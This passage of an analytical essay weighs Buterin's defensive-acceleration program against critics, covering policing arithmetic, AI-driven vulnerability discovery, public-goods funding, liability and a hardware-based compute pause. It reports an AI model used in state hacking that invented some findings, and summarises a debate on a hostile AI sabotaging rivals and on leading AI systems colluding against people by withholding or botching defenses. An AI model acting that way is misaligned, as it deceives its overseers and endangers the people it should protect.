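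It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Buterin admits that the categories blur. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, expects the distinction to be harder to draw than Buterin suggests, because most technologies have both offensive and defensive uses and many governments have described their nuclear weapons as defensive. Missile shields raise the same problem, since a weak one is most useful to a country that strikes first.

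### How much policing would remain?

If 100 people a year try to cause a global catastrophe and governments want a 99 percent chance each year that none succeeds, police and defenses together can let through only about one attempt in 10,000.

| Attempts that defenses would contain | Attempts that police must stop first |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| 90% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | None |

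Stopping 99.99 percent of attempts in advance would probably take something like the panopticon, but stopping 99 percent might not. If screening DNA orders cut unauthorized access a hundredfold, as Esvelt expects, screening plus defenses that contained 99 percent of releases would roughly meet the target. This assumes that the two layers fail independently. In practice, the attackers who got past screening would tend to be the most skilled, and they would choose the pathogens that filters and vaccines handle worst. Easy nukes have no effective defense, so prevention alone would have to meet the target.

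Buterin estimates that better air, rapid testing and stronger immunity could together cut the spread of airborne diseases 10- to 20-fold, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles. But if each measles patient would otherwise infect 15 people, a tenfold cut would leave 1.5, and the disease would keep spreading. Stopping it in that case would take a cut of more than 15-fold, so only the upper half of his range supports the claim.

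### Software as a test

Software should be the easiest place for d/acc to succeed. Defenders control the code, can copy a repair with almost no effort, and can search for flaws with the same AI models as attackers. Buterin expects defenders to end up with a strong advantage, because developers with good enough tools would find every important flaw before releasing a program. This is the later part of the curve that Garfinkel and Dafoe described, where attackers run out of gaps. He expects some flaws to remain, either because nobody stated correctly what the program should do or because security isn't important for that program. His evidence, a decline in errors per thousand lines of code, is weak because it came from an AI tool's survey and assumes the best security techniques.

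Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, is less confident. He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense, and considered how AI might change each. Defenders choose how to build their networks, and an attacker has to get past every layer. But attackers choose the time and the target, need only one success, and face less bureaucracy. Small organizations cannot afford the large security teams that banks and technology companies employ. The estimates Lohn cites for the cost of an attack differ by a factor of a million.

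Results since then support both. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used open-source programs and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. Three months later the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations and broken into a few. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though the AI also invented some of its findings.

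In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In tests of whether its models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, the new model succeeded 181 times, while an earlier one succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave early access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws first.

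The head start was very useful for at least one of them. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws that the model had found in a single release of its Firefox browser, compared with 22 found with the earlier model. But Anthropic said at the time of the announcement that developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the flaws the model had found.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of flaw-finding shows why that delay matters. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, attackers can find 100 of them at random, and defenders with a head start have found 900.

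| What has happened | Flaws that attackers could use |
|---|---|
| Defenders had no head start | 100 |
| Developers have repaired 9 of the 900, and the owner has installed the repairs | 99 |
| Developers have repaired all 900, and the owner has installed the repairs | 10 |
| Developers have repaired all 900, but the owner has installed none | Up to 910 |

The last row is the worst because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread to more than 200,000 computers, two months after Microsoft had released a fix. The security company Mandiant found that attackers' average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches found that organizations had fully fixed only about half of the known flaws in devices such as firewalls within the year, taking a median of 32 days.

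AI therefore looks able to largely solve the problem of finding flaws for defenders, as Buterin predicted, but installing the repairs depends on people and old equipment. Automatic updates help, but they rely on a central company. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The early access of 2026 was also centralized, because Anthropic decided who would get protection first. Buterin would prefer tools for finding flaws to be openly available, but if Anthropic had published the model at once, attackers would have had it as soon as defenders did.

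### Who pays for the defenses?

Defensive acceleration also depends on someone building the defenses. Replying to Buterin in an online discussion, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged. He added that even after Covid, governments had neither stopped gain-of-function research nor invested massively in fast defenses. The United States has since stopped funding the most dangerous gain-of-function research, but it did so more than six years after the pandemic began.

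Nielsen attributes the shortage to the fact that safety is a public good, so the people who provide it receive little of its value. The makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the benefit, and he thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He thinks d/acc leaves open how to make safety more profitable.

One of Buterin's answers is new ways of funding public goods. Under quadratic funding, which donors have used to support open-source software, a project that receives donations c₁, c₂ and so on gets a total of

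(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

Under quadratic funding, a hundred people who give $1 each would bring a project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 would bring it $100. A matching fund pays the difference between the donations and the total. The formula rewards broad support, but Buterin admits that it can become a popularity contest. Widely used projects that get little notice may receive nothing, and in software those are often the ones that most need repairs.

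His newer proposal, deep funding, asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to some result. AI models fill in the comparisons the jurors did not make, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight. He prefers narrow questions because people answer broad ones badly. In one study, people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. These methods could divide money more sensibly, but somebody still has to supply it.

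So far, much of the support for defensive acceleration has come from a few donors. A windfall of cryptocurrency in 2021 paid for Balvi, Buterin's fund for research on Covid and other airborne diseases. Balvi requires its projects to be open source and has supported work on germicidal light, air monitoring, vaccines, masks and the early detection of outbreaks. A separate fund, CryptoRelief, first responded to the Covid crisis and then turned to medical research in India. Developers have also built Zupass, which lets people prove that they hold a ticket or belong to a group without revealing who they are. Thousands of people have used it at conferences. 80,000 Hours has promoted "def/acc at EF", a program run by the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. In January 2026 Buterin said he had set aside 16,384 ether, worth about $45 million at the time, for secure and open technology.

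Most of these projects are research or pilots. The sum Buterin set aside in 2026 would pay for less than a tenth of the respirators Snyder-Beattie wants for essential workers in the United States alone. Buterin notes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary. The program has shown that some defensive tools work and that people will fund them, but it has not yet protected a whole population against anything Bostrom would call a black ball.

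### When one side has a long lead

Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) questions who would have the tools to build such defenses. He agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular strategy, such as a biological attack, and that defenses have a better chance if AI advances more slowly. But he fears that a hostile AI with a six-month lead could sabotage its rivals or think of an attack they had missed.

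Tom Davidson, a researcher in the discussion, thought six months mattered less than Kokotajlo supposed, because an attacker would also need years to build physical infrastructure. Abram Demski, another researcher, objected that if every leading AI cooperated against people, the defenses would have to come from those same systems, which could withhold them or do the work badly. Davidson replied that human experts could compare the AI's proposals with their own and notice a missing idea. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether defenders have at least one capable AI they can trust and whether people recognize sabotage.

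Buterin also says his defenses would work only if local authorities kept control of physical security, the hostile AI could not hack every defense at once, and it did not control what people believe. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, and the three were independent, there would be about a 50 percent chance that all of them held.

He does not think protection has to be complete, however, because an AI that already had a powerful position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail even partly. This is a good point about an attacker with something to lose, but it does not apply to human members of the apocalyptic residual, who may accept failure and punishment.

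### Liability and a pause button

In *d/acc*, Buterin considers what rules he would add to defensive tools if dangerous AI were only about five years away. His first choice is to make people liable for harm they cause with AI. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does, but include the companies that offer or develop it, since many users could not pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to do great harm. That would give hospitals, laboratories and data centers a reason to buy defenses without an official telling them which ones to buy.

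As with Skene's proposal to make sellers liable for what their customers do, the incentive is limited by how much the owner has to lose. Insurance requirements could raise that limit, but no insurer could cover the death of 15 percent of humanity.

If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let the hardware keep running only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so nobody could exempt a favored company or army. The scheme would not cover consumer computers.

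This scheme is less centralized than the panopticon, because it monitors machines instead of people and three bodies share the decision, but it is hardly decentralized. Governments would have to agree on the bodies, make every manufacturer install the chip and inspect data centers. Any one of the bodies could then stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign. In Bostrom's terms, the scheme would be a narrow form of global governance.

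Requiring all three bodies to sign makes it easy to stop the machines. If each body independently has a 60 percent chance of refusing in a real emergency, the chance that the machines stop is about 94 percent. If two signatures were enough to keep them running, it would fall to 65 percent. The rule also makes mistaken or political shutdowns more likely. If each body had a 2 percent chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, the yearly chance of an unjustified shutdown would be about 6 percent.

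A pause would also wear off. Buterin expects a laptop to be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. If better software cut the computing needed for a given result threefold every year, it would take about two years to cancel a tenfold reduction in available computing power and about four to cancel a hundredfold one. He therefore calls liability and the pause stopgaps, useful for gaining time to install defenses.

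Barnett and Scher (2025), who reject d/acc, propose something similar in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. The main difference is that Buterin wants a year or two to build defenses, while Barnett and Scher think researchers might need decades to learn how to make advanced AI safe.

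### Dangers with no defense

Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to attack with than to defend against. Clean air and respirators partly protect against pathogens that spread between people. Buterin acknowledges that his biological arguments do not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. He thinks neither would allow a sudden and complete victory over humanity, but an attack that fell well short of that could still kill 15 percent of the world's population.

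Kokotajlo would prefer defense, or "armored sheep", where it is possible, but wants to decide case by case. He points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor would not be feasible. Buterin used nearly the same example to show the limits of defense, so the two disagree mostly about how many dangers resemble murder. The comparison also weakens the case for policing, because policing murder can be acceptable even when some murders still happen, while policing a pathogen able to kill billions would have to prevent every release.

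Nielsen considers d/acc very sensible if the world contains no recipes for ruin, but only "a good start" if it does, because it includes no way to keep people from discovering one. He thinks the only sensible way to govern such a recipe would probably be to remain ignorant of it. That would be hard to combine with the openness Buterin values. Publishing the research behind a vaccine lets people check the work and make the vaccine themselves, but it also spreads knowledge that somebody might use to work out a recipe.
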